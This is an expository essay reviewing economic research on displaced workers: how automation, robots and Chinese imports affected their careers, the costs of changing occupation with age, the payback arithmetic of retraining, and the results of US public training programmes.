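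Cortes (2019), in *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*, reviews research showing that men with little education and women with a moderate amount contributed most to the decline in routine work. The women include many who would once have become secretaries or bookkeeping clerks. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, find that the same groups account for a substantial part of both the rise in the number of people without work and the growth of low-paid manual jobs, such as cleaning and food service, over the period.

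This evidence of large-scale occupational downgrading is weaker than the telephone study's because it compares different people in different decades, such as 40-year-old women with a high school diploma in each. The typists of the earlier decade may have stayed in their jobs until they retired, while the later group went straight from school into care work. As more women went to college, those who stopped at high school may also have become a less advantaged group than in their mothers' generation. In a model of the economy that Cortes and his co-authors built, automation by itself explained only a small part of the combined changes.

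Women adjusted to the loss of routine jobs more easily than men did, and became more likely to move into better-paid office work that was not routine. For a secretary in 1990, that might have meant running the office or managing its accounts. Optimists have this kind of move in mind, but it is hard to say how many of the women who made it had first lost a job.

### Dutch firms that automated

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) covers both offices and factories in the Netherlands, and comes closer to observing the moment of automation. It uses a survey that asks firms how much they spend on automation, a question few countries ask. The data cover firms in all private industries outside finance, from 2000 to 2016 according to an earlier draft by Bessen and colleagues. Firms tend to spend little on automation for years and then a great deal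 at once, so the study could compare people whose employer had just had such a burst of spending with similar people whose employer had not.

Bessen and colleagues found that after a burst of automation at a firm, workers who were already there became more likely to leave. Over the next five years, these workers lost wages equal to 9% of one year's earnings on average, mainly because they worked fewer days. For someone earning €30,000 a year, that is €2,700 in total.

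The Dutch average includes everyone who was at the firm, most of whom presumably kept their jobs. This could explain why it is so much smaller than the losses in Pennsylvania, where long-serving displaced workers were still losing a quarter of their old pay every year five years later. If automation pushed out one Dutch worker in ten and left the rest unharmed, each person who left would have lost 90% of a year's earnings over the five years, which is much closer to the Pennsylvania losses. The true proportion may be quite different, and some of those who stayed may also have gained or lost. Losses were larger at small firms, and for older workers and those with a mid-level education.

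Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers. This counts against the bleaker accounts of office automation, since computers are what changed clerical work. The difference may be that a new computer system usually lets people keep their jobs with somewhat different tasks, whereas an automated warehouse or packing line eliminates whole jobs. Timing may also matter, since many of the typing and filing jobs that computers could easily eliminate had probably gone by 2000.

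### Robots in German factories

Germany installed industrial robots earlier and more densely than the US, and its social security records follow nearly every private-sector employee. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) uses these records to study the period from 1994 to 2014. The car industry added the most robots, more than 100 per thousand workers.

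Nobody recorded how many robots each district had, so Dauth and colleagues estimated it from the mix of local industries. For each industry, they multiplied its share of the district's jobs by the number of robots that it added nationally per thousand workers, and then added up the results:

predicted exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry).

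If an industry added 100 robots per thousand workers, a district with a tenth of its jobs in that industry would be assigned 10 robots per thousand workers from it. German firms might buy robots for reasons that also affect hiring, such as a surge in orders, so the study used only the variation in districts' robot exposure that robot purchases in other rich countries could predict.

Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about two more jobs elsewhere, mainly in firms that provide services to other businesses. The estimate for jobs elsewhere is imprecise, but there is no sign that total employment fell. These changes in job numbers resemble those that followed the automation of telephone exchanges, but the effect on people who were already employed was different. German factory workers in districts with more robots were more likely than others to still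 be at their original plant 20 years later.

Workers spent about three-quarters of this extra time at the old plant in a different occupation. The new occupations typically paid more, employed more graduates and involved fewer routine tasks. A welder whose plant bought welding robots might, for example, have moved into planning production or checking quality. Dauth and colleagues found no evidence that these workers had gone to university, so they presumably learned the new work on the job or in shorter courses. This is the clearest case in these studies of factory workers moving up because of automation, but the workers were not displaced, since they never lost their jobs.

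Those who did leave fared badly. Dauth and colleagues also followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers aged 22 to 44 in 1994 and added up their earnings over the next 20 years. The table compares workers from an industry that added many robots (26 per thousand workers) with workers from one that added few (5.5 per thousand). The differences are percentages of annual pay in 1994, calculated from the study's estimates.

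| Where they earned it | Difference in earnings over 20 years |
| --- | --- |
| Original employer | +43% |
| Other manufacturing employers | −37% |
| Outside manufacturing | −15% |
| Total | −9% |

The estimated net loss in earnings from robots is about €3,400 over two decades and could easily be zero. It combines large gains at the old employer with somewhat larger losses everywhere else. Part of this pattern arises because workers who stay put earn nothing at other firms. Even so, Dauth and colleagues conclude that workers who had to change plant or leave manufacturing lost a good deal and did not easily recover. Robots therefore widened the gap between workers who had started out much alike, depending on whether their employer kept them.

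Luck and ability may have played a part in that, but so did institutions. In districts with above-average union membership, robots' effect on keeping workers at their old plant was twice as large as elsewhere. Layoffs are costly for German employers, and works councils have a say in how plants reorganise. An employer that cannot easily dismiss a welder has a good reason to train him for another job. The same technology might displace far more workers in a country where dismissal is easier, so the German results are a poor guide to what American workers should expect.

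Young Germans adjusted before they started work. More than half of the lost manufacturing jobs were ones that new entrants would otherwise have taken, and many of these entrants went into services instead. In districts with more robots, a larger share of people under 30 had degrees and a smaller share had completed apprenticeships. The share with degrees was only about a third of a percentage point higher in a district with high exposure to robots than in one with low exposure. Dauth and colleagues think these young people may have ended up better off than they would have been in a factory, because their jobs involved less routine work, but this remains an open question.

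### American factory towns and Chinese imports

The most detailed evidence on American factory workers comes from studies of trade rather than automation. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and became the world's leading exporter of manufactured goods. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) lists textiles and furniture among the industries that came under heavy pressure.

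Import competition and robots both eliminate factory jobs, and a machine operator who loses one needs a new occupation. But a plant that buys robots often becomes more productive and may be able to move some of its staff into better jobs, as in Germany, while a plant that loses its customers to a Chinese competitor cannot. The trade evidence is therefore useful for understanding what happens to people after a factory job disappears, but it probably underestimates how many workers can stay at a plant that automates.

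In their first studies of areas exposed to Chinese competition, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that manufacturing jobs had vanished and other jobs had not made up for them. That evidence mostly ended around 2007. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) extended it to 2019 and linked payroll and census records to follow individual workers. They compared local areas that were more and less exposed to the competition.

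By 2019 the more exposed areas had recovered, gaining more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost inside it, relative to less exposed areas. Most of the relative growth was in jobs in the bottom third of the national earnings range, in industries such as retail, hospitality and schools. Former factory workers seldom took the new jobs. According to Autor and colleagues, the recovery came almost entirely from young adults and from immigrants taking their first US jobs.

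For every thousand people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 and were still of working age in 2019, a one-standard-deviation increase in their area's exposure led to about 12 fewer working in manufacturing in the same area, 25 more working there outside manufacturing, and 16 fewer working in a different area. Autor and colleagues found that exposed workers became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although economists had expected people to move away from places in trouble.

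By 2019 exposed workers were nearly as likely to have a job as other former manufacturing workers, but their pay had fallen behind. Autor and colleagues divided jobs into three equal groups by earnings and tracked workers' moves between them. Factory workers who started in the bottom or middle third became less likely to reach the top third, and those from the middle also became more likely to fall to the bottom. Workers who started in the top third lost jobs during the first decade, then mostly returned to well-paid ones.

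These results compare areas with each other, so they are consistent with some workers moving up. Factory workers in less exposed areas often rose into better-paid jobs as they got older, and some in exposed areas did too. The competition made such promotions rarer, even for middle earners who stayed in manufacturing. Many young people went into low-paid services, but after 2014 college-educated newcomers moved quickly into jobs outside manufacturing in the top third of pay. Because of these newcomers, an exposed area's job figures for 2019 could easily give the false impression that its factory workers had retrained.

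### Which workers moved up

*Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2016) examines what separated workers who moved into better jobs from those who moved into worse ones, though it looks at routine workers in general, not just displaced ones. It uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a US survey that has questioned the same families for decades. The paper's 2011 draft covers 1976 to 2007.

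In Cortes's theory, ability raises pay a little in manual service jobs, more in routine jobs, and most in non-routine office jobs, so people of middling ability choose routine work. If automation lowers routine pay, the most and least able routine workers leave first. The most able do better by moving up to non-routine office work, and the least able by moving down to jobs such as cleaning or personal care. Those in the middle stay, and their pay grows more slowly.

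In the survey, routine workers of relatively high ability were more likely to switch to non-routine office work, and those of relatively low ability to non-routine manual work. The extra pay that routine jobs once offered also shrank considerably. The best bookkeeper in an office thus had a fair chance of becoming an accounts manager, but her success is weak evidence that her less able colleagues could have done the same.

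In his 2019 review, Cortes reports that men who stayed in routine jobs had much slower long-run wage growth than men who left, including those who left for lower-skilled manual jobs. This appears at first to contradict the evidence that displaced workers suffer large earnings losses when they change occupation, and it is the best support in this literature for advising workers to leave declining occupations.

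The two findings probably do not contradict each other, because most people who change occupation have not lost a job. A man who leaves an assembly line when a friend offers him a better-paid job as a driver counts as having moved to manual work, and so does a man who takes the first driving job he can find after a layoff. Men who leave by choice can wait for a good offer, and they may be the majority. Many of those who switched also took a pay cut in the first year, though they were better off later. Leaving routine work early therefore looks like sound advice for someone who still has a job, but it is less reassuring for those who wait until they are laid off.

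Swedish evidence suggests that workers in declining occupations can avoid large losses in earnings. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023) used old employment forecasts to identify occupations that had declined unexpectedly. They compared people who worked in these occupations in the mid-1980s with similar people in other occupations. Those in the declining occupations earned 2% to 5% less in total from 1986 to 2013. People who had started out among the lowest paid in their occupation lost considerably more. Part of the loss came from time spent unemployed or in retraining.

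An average loss of 2% to 5% is small compared with what displaced workers usually lose. As in the Dutch study, the average includes everyone who began in the affected occupations, even those who kept their jobs until they retired. Still, these workers lost on average in a country that spends heavily on retraining. If most people in declining occupations had moved into better-paid work, the average should have been a gain.

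Few displaced workers in any of these cases seem to have moved into better-paid occupations, although a precise rate is hard to give. In the 1933 survey of telephone operators, eight of the 78 women had clerical jobs and four were in the group that included nurses. Counting all 12 as having moved up gives a crude rate of 15%, which is too high because clerical jobs paid about the same as operating a switchboard. In the January 2026 survey, about 9% of long-tenured displaced workers were known to be in full-time jobs that paid at least a fifth more than the ones they had lost, whether or not they had changed occupation. Neither figure is an exact measure, and the two come from very different economies, but a reasonable guess is that about one displaced worker in ten moved into a better-paid occupation.

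The displaced workers who moved into better-paid work mostly already had an advantage, such as high ability or good pay within their old occupation. Workers who were never displaced moved up more often, because their employers found them better jobs in the same plant. The largest share of the new work went to people who were still at school when the old jobs disappeared, and for many of them it paid no better than the old jobs.

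## The cost of changing occupation, and why it rises with age

Many displaced workers have to leave their occupation to find any work. Dismissal makes changing occupation eleven times as likely, according to research by Ljubica Nedelkoska in the Complexity Science Hub's *It's not a match! Skill mismatch after job loss*. Workers who change occupation lose money even when a new job is waiting. This loss, called the switching cost, includes forgone pay, fees, and skills and experience that no longer earn anything.

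### Skills that lose their value

Part of an experienced worker's pay rewards knowing one occupation well. Kambourov and Manovskii (2009), in *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, found that five years in an occupation go with wages 12% to 20% higher, other things being equal. If a bookkeeper with five years' experience earns $45,000, roughly $4,800 to $7,500 of that depends on that experience. Once they took time in the occupation into account, time with the same employer or in the same industry mattered relatively little. So a bookkeeper whose firm closes should not lose much if other firms want bookkeepers, but she could lose more if the whole occupation is shrinking.

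She would not lose all of that experience by moving, because some of what she knows is useful elsewhere. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, give the example of a carpenter, who can use more of his skills as a cabinet maker than as a baker. They set out to measure how far apart occupations are, using German surveys that asked workers which of 19 tasks they did, such as repairing, bookkeeping or teaching. For each occupation they took the share of workers who did each task (q), and then compared occupations a and b with the formula

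distance = 1 − Σ(qₐ × q_b) / √(Σqₐ² × Σq_b²).

The sums run over the 19 tasks. The distance is 0 if two occupations combine tasks in the same proportions and 1 if they have no tasks in common. Office clerks and accountants are 0.08 apart, assemblers and warehouse keepers 0.37, and bankers and unskilled construction workers 0.94, the largest distance in the data.

Suppose, as a simplified example with invented figures, that all work is either analytical or manual, and that analytical tasks make up 80% of a bookkeeper's work, 70% of a payroll clerk's and 20% of a baker's. If the distance between two jobs is the difference between these shares, payroll is 0.1 away from bookkeeping and baking is 0.6 away. Gathmann and Schönberg assume that the fraction of task skills a worker can transfer is 1 minus the distance, so ten years of bookkeeping would be worth nine years of experience in payroll but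 four in a bakery.

Gathmann and Schönberg estimated the cost of changing occupation using the social security records of more than 100,000 West German men, including some who had lost their jobs when a plant closed. They calculated that a university graduate displaced after ten years in an occupation would lose 12.3% of his wage if he moved to a similar one and 30.1% if he moved to a very different one. On a wage of $45,000, that is about $5,500 and $13,500. They found the same pattern at other levels of education. The true losses are probably larger, because the calculation leaves out the value of having found work that suited the worker.

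Workers can still move into better-paid work despite these losses, which measure only what their own skills are worth after the move. An occupation that pays everyone more could make up for them. The best prospect is therefore an occupation that involves similar tasks and pays better, as accounting does for an office clerk. But similar tasks tend to be automated by the same technology. A clerk who moves to a similar occupation keeps most of her skills but may soon face the software that eliminated her last job, and to avoid it she would have to enter an occupation where far fewer of her skills apply.

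Several findings suggest that the loss grows over a career. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) reviews surveys in which displaced blue-collar workers' losses rose by 1% to 2% for each year with their old employer. People who lost a job after one year could expect to find another at nearly the same pay, while for those displaced after 20 years, the new job typically paid 20% to 40% less. Losses for white-collar workers were about half as large. In Washington State, workers with at least six years at their employer were earning about 30% less four years after losing the job, compared with 10% less for those with one and a half to three years.

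Experienced workers also seem to avoid distant moves. Among the German graduates, ten years of experience reduced the average distance of occupation changes by 0.16, a large amount on this scale. The reduction was only about 0.03 for men who had done an apprenticeship. Lost skills are one possible reason, but people also tend to find work that suits them as they get older, so they have less reason to try something very different. Most of these men were young, with average ages of 26 to 32 depending on education, so the German figures are weak evidence about people in their late fifties.

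### New requirements in the old occupation

A displaced worker may have to change occupation even when employers are still hiring for the old one. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used the skill requirements in nearly all US online job adverts to estimate how much technology had changed each occupation. They concluded that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss.

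Technology can lower a worker's earnings after a layoff it didn't cause, so the 45% is not the share of job losses caused by technology. For example, a bookkeeper may lose her job because her employer went bankrupt in a recession. If she has used one ledger program for 15 years and the available bookkeeping jobs now require three others, she may end up as a receptionist, where her skills are still good enough but the pay is lower. Technology then explains part of her lost earnings.

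In *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, a Stone Centre summary of their research, Braxton and Taska compare the growth in each occupation's computer and software requirements between 2007 and 2017 with the earnings losses of people in the government's survey of displaced workers. Losses were largest in the occupations where requirements had grown fastest. People who left those occupations accounted for this result, as one would expect if they no longer had the skills to stay. The occupations may also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that software requirements caused the losses.

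If Braxton and Taska are right, the cheapest useful training may often be for the occupation a worker already knows. A bookkeeper with 15 years' experience who needs to learn three new programs could do so in weeks and keep the value of that experience. She would regain her old pay rather than move into better-paid work, and only while employers still wanted bookkeepers.

New technology can lower older workers' earnings even when it increases employment in their occupation. *Technology and Labor Displacement*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to distinguish technologies that replace labour from those that assist it. Technologies that replace labour predicted lower earnings for all workers who already had jobs. Technologies that assist labour were associated with higher employment in an occupation but lower earnings for the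 people already in it, mainly those who were older or highly paid. A plausible reason is that a new tool makes experience with the old one worth less, and older workers have more of that experience.

### Ten years after a job loss

In April 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published a study of how long such losses last. They used US surveys that followed more than 20,000 people, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most. They then compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with other displaced workers and with people who had never been displaced.

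Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*, reports that people displaced from these occupations took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and that their loss of real earnings on returning to work was more than 3% larger. Mei and Rindels attribute this mainly to occupational downgrading, as many moved into more routine jobs that required less analytical or interpersonal skill. Over the ten years after the job loss, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

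The 10-point gap is much smaller than the 25% loss among Pennsylvania's long-serving workers, perhaps partly because the Goldman study also includes people who lost jobs early in their careers. People born in the 1980s were at most 46 when the study came out, so it is weaker evidence about displacement at 55.

Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over the decade as others displaced by technology. They changed occupation more readily and moved into jobs with more analytical work. In a recession, the gap in time unemployed between people displaced by technology and other displaced workers widened by about three weeks. The risks of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force each rose by a further five percentage points.

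People who took a vocational or technical course within three years of losing their job saw their wages grow about two percentage points more over the next decade than those who didn't, and were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. Wallace, in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment*, quotes Mei and Rindels as saying that retrained workers tend to "move up the occupational ladder" into jobs requiring advanced skills. These findings are real support for the optimists because they concern workers displaced by technology and cover ten years.

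But the gain in wages is small. For a worker who starts the decade on $45,000, two extra percentage points of growth over the ten years add $900 to annual pay by the end. If the gain built up evenly, it would total about $4,500 over the decade, not counting any benefit from steadier work. That could pay for a cheap evening course but not make up for two years without a wage.

Selection may also have made this gain look larger or smaller than it was. The lower risk of unemployment is harder to dismiss because the difference is large, but determined people are more likely to enrol and probably also keep their jobs longer.

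### When a course pays for itself

Economists treat training as an investment, with costs now and higher pay later. Jacobson and colleagues use a standard formula for deciding whether it is worth making:

net gain = G × (1 − 1/(1 + r)^N) / r − C.

G is the increase in yearly pay from training, N is the number of working years left, and r is the interest rate after inflation. C is the cost, including fees, transport, childcare and the pay a trainee gives up. Dividing by powers of 1 + r, known as discounting, accounts for a dollar in 20 years being worth less than a dollar today.

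In their example, a course costs $10,000 and raises pay by $2,000 a year, and the interest rate is 2%. After the cost of the course, a 30-year-old with 35 years of work left gains $40,000 in present value, and a 50-year-old with 15 years left gains $15,700. The 50-year-old would need a raise of about $3,900 a year to gain as much as the 30-year-old.

Such a cheap course is unlikely to make up for a serious loss of earnings. Jacobson and colleagues also consider a man whose pay has fallen from $30,000 to $25,000 a year. If training earned the 7% return that economists typically find for schooling, he would have to invest just over $70,000 to restore his old pay. That might cover 20 months of training, with $30,000 in direct costs and about $40,000 in forgone pay. This calculation treats the extra $5,000 a year as permanent, so a man close to retirement would get back much less.

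The following example, with invented inputs, shows how much age matters for a course of that size. It lasts two years and costs $80,000, made up of $20,000 in fees and expenses and $60,000 in forgone pay. It raises pay by $8,000 a year from the end of the course until retirement at 65, and the interest rate is 4%. Since the gains begin only after two years, they have to be discounted for those years too. For a 30-year-old, who will work for 33 years after the course, they are worth

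$8,000 × 18.15 / 1.04² ≈ $134,000,

where 18.15 is the value of receiving $1 a year for 33 years. A 55-year-old has only eight years left after the course, so the multiplier is 6.73 and the gains are worth about $50,000. The 30-year-old comes out $54,000 ahead and the 55-year-old loses $30,000. The oldest person who would break even is about 48.

This assumes the new job keeps its advantage until retirement. Suppose instead that after each year there is a 10% chance the advantage disappears for good, perhaps because machines take over the new occupation too.

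| Age at start of course | Value of gains if they last until 65 | Value with a 10% yearly chance that they end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | $134,000 | $52,000 |
| 45 | $94,000 | $49,000 |
| 55 | $50,000 | $36,000 |

With that risk, the gains from the course are worth less than its $80,000 cost at all of these ages. The last column treats the first year's gain as certain. If the advantage could disappear before the first year's pay, the 30-year-old's gains would be worth about $47,000. Uncertainty reduces the value of training most for the young, because their case for it depends on pay they would receive decades from now. The sceptics' point that nobody can forecast which jobs will last therefore matters even for people at the start of their careers.

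The result also depends heavily on what the worker would do instead of training. If the 55-year-old had no prospect of a job for the next two years, she would give up no pay by studying, so her cost would fall to $20,000. The course would then leave her $30,000 better off if the gains lasted. Training during a deep recession can make sense for people who would be right to refuse it when jobs are plentiful.

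A course can pay for itself and still leave a worker earning less than she did in her old job. If the displaced bookkeeper's alternative is a shop job at $32,000, a course that adds $8,000 a year raises her pay to $40,000. That is well worth the cost at 30, but it is still $5,000 below her old wage. To earn more than she used to, she needs a gain of more than $13,000 a year, and a course that could reliably provide that would also be worth taking at 55.

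### Older students at community colleges

The best evidence on how courses affect older displaced workers comes from Washington State in the early 1990s. Community colleges there, as elsewhere in the US, offered heavily subsidised courses lasting up to two years. *The Impact of Community College Retraining on Older Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) used administrative records to compare displaced workers who took these courses with those who did not, counting everyone aged 35 or over as older.

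An academic year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 7% for older men and about 10% for older women, with similar effects for younger workers. At those rates, two years of courses would add roughly $4,500 to $6,400 a year to the bookkeeper's $32,000 alternative, less than the $8,000 in the invented example. At $6,400, even a 45-year-old would lose money, with gains worth about $75,000 against a cost of $80,000.

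The actual students did better than that because they paid about $1,500 of the $8,000 that a year's teaching cost. On average, they took about 0.6 of a year's worth of courses. Jacobson and colleagues calculated that, for a year of courses, each dollar of the student's own costs returned $2.27 for older men and $3.05 for older women, compared with $3.88 and $4.52 for younger men and women. When they included the cost to taxpayers, the return fell to about $1.34 for older men and $1.49 for older women.

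These returns assume that older students had 22 more years of work ahead of them, which Jacobson and colleagues think is probably too many. The older men who trained were 43 on average. If the same yearly gains lasted only ten years, the return per dollar of a student's own costs would drop to roughly $1.30 for men and $1.70 for women. With taxpayers' costs included, the return would fall below a dollar for both. A course could still be a reasonable choice for a 55-year-old, mainly because other people were paying for most of it.

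The subject mattered more than the student's age. Across all ages, a year of more quantitative courses raised men's earnings by about 14% and women's by 29%, while less quantitative courses showed little sign of a benefit. Among older men, quantitative courses raised earnings by about 10%. About half of men's credits and nearly two-thirds of women's were in less quantitative subjects. Some people may have lacked the mathematics for quantitative courses, so pushing everyone into them might not produce the same gains.

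Selection is a problem here too. The students had more education than other displaced workers their age, though they had earned about the same before losing their jobs. Jacobson and colleagues controlled for earlier pay and other differences, but they warn that people who train are probably those who expect to benefit most. Larger subsidies would attract people with less to gain.

An older person needs a larger yearly gain to make a course worthwhile, so older people who enrol should on average gain more per year than younger students. Jacobson and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the two groups had similar gains. Perhaps some older students enrolled for other reasons, such as having nothing better to do while they looked for work.

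### Why older workers turn down training

About 15% of the displaced workers in Washington completed at least one college course around the time they lost their jobs, and the share fell steadily with age. After adjusting for education, earlier pay and other differences, Jacobson and colleagues found that men aged 20 to 24 were 23 percentage points more likely to enrol than men aged 55 to 60. The gap was 6 points for men aged 35 to 39 and 3 points for those aged 50 to 54. Older people may enrol less because they are unwilling to train, unable to, or right to think that it would not pay.

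A person is unwilling to retrain if they turn down a course they could afford, complete and profit from. Some people dislike classrooms or cannot imagine themselves in another occupation, and Jacobson and colleagues mention a psychological barrier to going back to school. But older men who did enrol were almost as likely as younger men to complete a course, and they earned nearly as many credits, except in the youngest and oldest groups. This suggests that people do not generally become unable to learn after 35, at least among those confident enough to enrol.

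More often, workers can't change occupation because they lack money or credentials. Many families don't have the savings to pay for training, and a bank is unlikely to lend to an unemployed 50-year-old against future wages. Formal requirements can also exclude people who could do the work. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that roughly 85% of growing US jobs require a credential or certification, and that only about one in seven workers leaving declining occupations could move into growing ones with little or no retraining. These projections depend on the firm's own assumptions about automation, so the exact shares deserve less weight than the general point about credentials.

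Lack of information seems to be a smaller obstacle, though the evidence is thin. In a large randomised trial in 1996, two mass mailings about training had no effect on how many people enrolled. The trial targeted people with recent work experience, and perhaps few of them had been displaced.

Under the payback formula, refusing to retrain is rational for many people over 50. The 55-year-old in the invented example would lose $30,000 by taking the course, however keen she was to learn. A grant of $30,000 would persuade her to enrol, but society would still be spending $80,000 for gains worth $50,000. For someone who refused only because she could not get through two years without a wage, a loan would be enough, and both she and society might gain. Neither a grant nor a loan would do much for someone who simply did not want to go back to school.

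Employers' behaviour affects this calculation, because training pays only if somebody hires the trainee. Suppose employers in the new occupation turn away a third of qualified applicants over 50 because of their age. The expected gain from the course then falls from $8,000 a year to about $5,300, and more older people are right to refuse it. Their apparent reluctance to retrain would then be a result of age discrimination.

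Discrimination is hard to measure from how long people take to find work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports on a second Goldman Sachs study, of people who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The January 2026 survey of displaced workers also found that the share back in work fell steeply with age. Discrimination would produce both patterns, but so would narrower skills, poorer health, a reluctance to accept much lower pay, or enough savings to retire early.

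Mei suggests that workers with less time in their old job did better because their skills were less tied to one occupation. If so, older applicants would take longer to find work even if employers treated everyone alike. A better test for age discrimination would be to send employers pairs of applications that were identical except for the applicant's age, so that skills, health and savings could not explain a difference in replies.

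In the Washington results, a year of courses raised pay by similar percentages for people above and below 35, which shows that employers did not generally ignore older people's new qualifications. But these students were in their early forties on average, so they may have escaped the worst of any age discrimination. Jacobs and Canedy found that success declined with age among people in WIOA. They think their data may understate the decline because it excludes people who were still unemployed when they finished the programme.

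## What public training programmes have achieved

The US government has paid course fees for some workers since the 1962 act under which many women trained for clerical jobs. Congress has since redesigned the system four times, through the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act in 1973, the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) in 1982, the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) in 1998 and the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) in 2014. Disappointing results were one reason. *Federal Job Training Fails Again*, a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes the JTPA as an attempt to reform programmes that had not worked.

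WIA opened the system to many more people and introduced training vouchers. According to Jacobs and Canedy, about 500,000 people a year now go through the two main streams of its successor, WIOA. The Adult stream mostly serves people near the poverty line, and the Dislocated Worker stream serves people who have lost stable jobs. About 200,000 of them get training vouchers, which cost $500 million in total, or around $2,500 each. That is less than a third of what a year's teaching cost at Washington State's community colleges in the 1990s, so most of the courses are short. By comparison, the government spends about $25 billion a year on Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families pay for college.

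### The randomised trials

The Labor Department commissioned a national trial of the JTPA in 1986. It covered about 21,000 people at 16 sites, as Orr, Bell and colleagues report in *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs*. A lottery decided who could enrol. The control group had to stay out of the programme for 18 months, according to the GAO, Congress's audit agency. The trial included only adults on low incomes and young people who had left school, so it is weak evidence about people who have lost steady jobs.

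Adults and young people seem to have fared differently. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) reports that people offered JTPA services earned less than the control group during the programme but overtook it soon afterwards. Education Week (1994) reported a gloomier conclusion about young people. Robert Reich, then Labor Secretary, said the results showed a need for "better ways of serving low-income, disadvantaged youths". Jacobs and Canedy, drawing on a 2015 review, write that past randomised trials found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings. Any gain for JTPA adults was therefore probably modest.

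The WIA trial, reported in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017), is more useful here because it included the Dislocated Worker stream. From November 2011 to April 2013, the research firm Mathematica and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 randomly chosen areas to three groups. The basic group could use only what public job centres offer everyone. The staff-help group could also get individual advice, skills assessments and similar services. The full-service group could get all of these services and also apply for WIA money to train.

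The offer of WIA money made little difference to how many people trained. Within 30 months, half of the full-service group had enrolled in training, but so had 41% of the staff-help group, who paid for it themselves or found other funding. Only 31% of the full-service group used WIA money in the first 15 months, partly because many areas ran out of it. Mathematica found no significant difference in employment or earnings between the two groups over the 30 months. Only 41% of the people in the full-service group who had trained for a specific occupation found a job in it.

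Mathematica calls this evidence inconclusive. The offer of WIA money led only nine more people in every hundred to train. Even if training raised a trainee's pay by $1,500 a quarter, an excellent result, the offer would raise average pay in the full-service group by only $135 a quarter. Ordinary differences in pay between people could easily hide an effect that small, so the trial is compatible with both a large gain for trainees and no gain at all.

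The trial gives clearer support for help from staff. According to payroll records, the staff-help group earned about $3,300, or 7%, more than the basic group over three years. In a survey, the gain was $7,100, or 20%, over 30 months. These effects are surprisingly large for so little extra help, which included an average of 27 more minutes with an adviser. Advisers may have steered people towards better courses, since trainees in the staff-help group were more likely to earn a credential than those in the basic group.

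Participants in the full-service group earned somewhat less early on, when more of them were studying, and had not made up the difference by the end of the follow-up. Judging by those three years, the offer of training money probably cost both participants and taxpayers more than it returned. But national unemployment was close to 9% when the trial began, and funding for the two streams was at its lowest in more than a decade. About a quarter of the participants had not worked in the previous five years, so they were not recently displaced workers. Fortson and colleagues note that the results might have been different in a stronger economy or with more funding.

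### Trade Adjustment Assistance

People who lost their jobs to imports could get much longer training through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), another programme from 1962. TAA eventually paid for courses that could last more than two years. It also paid trainees a weekly income after their unemployment benefit ran out, which removed much of the financial risk that keeps experienced workers from retraining.

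Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was hard to get because workers first had to convince the government that they had lost their jobs to imports. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that officials rejected the first 26 applications and approved none until November 1969, more than six years into the programme. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut the payments and rejected most applications. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, of whom fewer than 50,000 entered training. Chinese imports eliminated as many as two million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s, so most people who needed TAA never received it. The programme lapsed in 2022.

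D'Amico and Schochet evaluated Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for people most of whom lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006. They could not use a lottery because everyone who qualified for TAA had a right to it, so they matched participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefit but did not qualify. Two-thirds of the participants received training, compared with 27% of the comparison group, and participants spent on average about eight times as many weeks in education and training.

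Participants earned much less than the comparison group in the first two years, as one would expect of people in long courses. In the fourth year they earned about $3,300 less when compared with everyone who had claimed unemployment benefit, including people who found a job within weeks, and roughly the same when compared only with people who had used up their benefit. The second group is probably more like TAA participants, most of whom had also been out of work for a long time. But it leaves out anyone who did well without TAA, so this comparison may overstate the programme's effect. D'Amico and Schochet treat the two results as the lower and upper bounds of the true effect.

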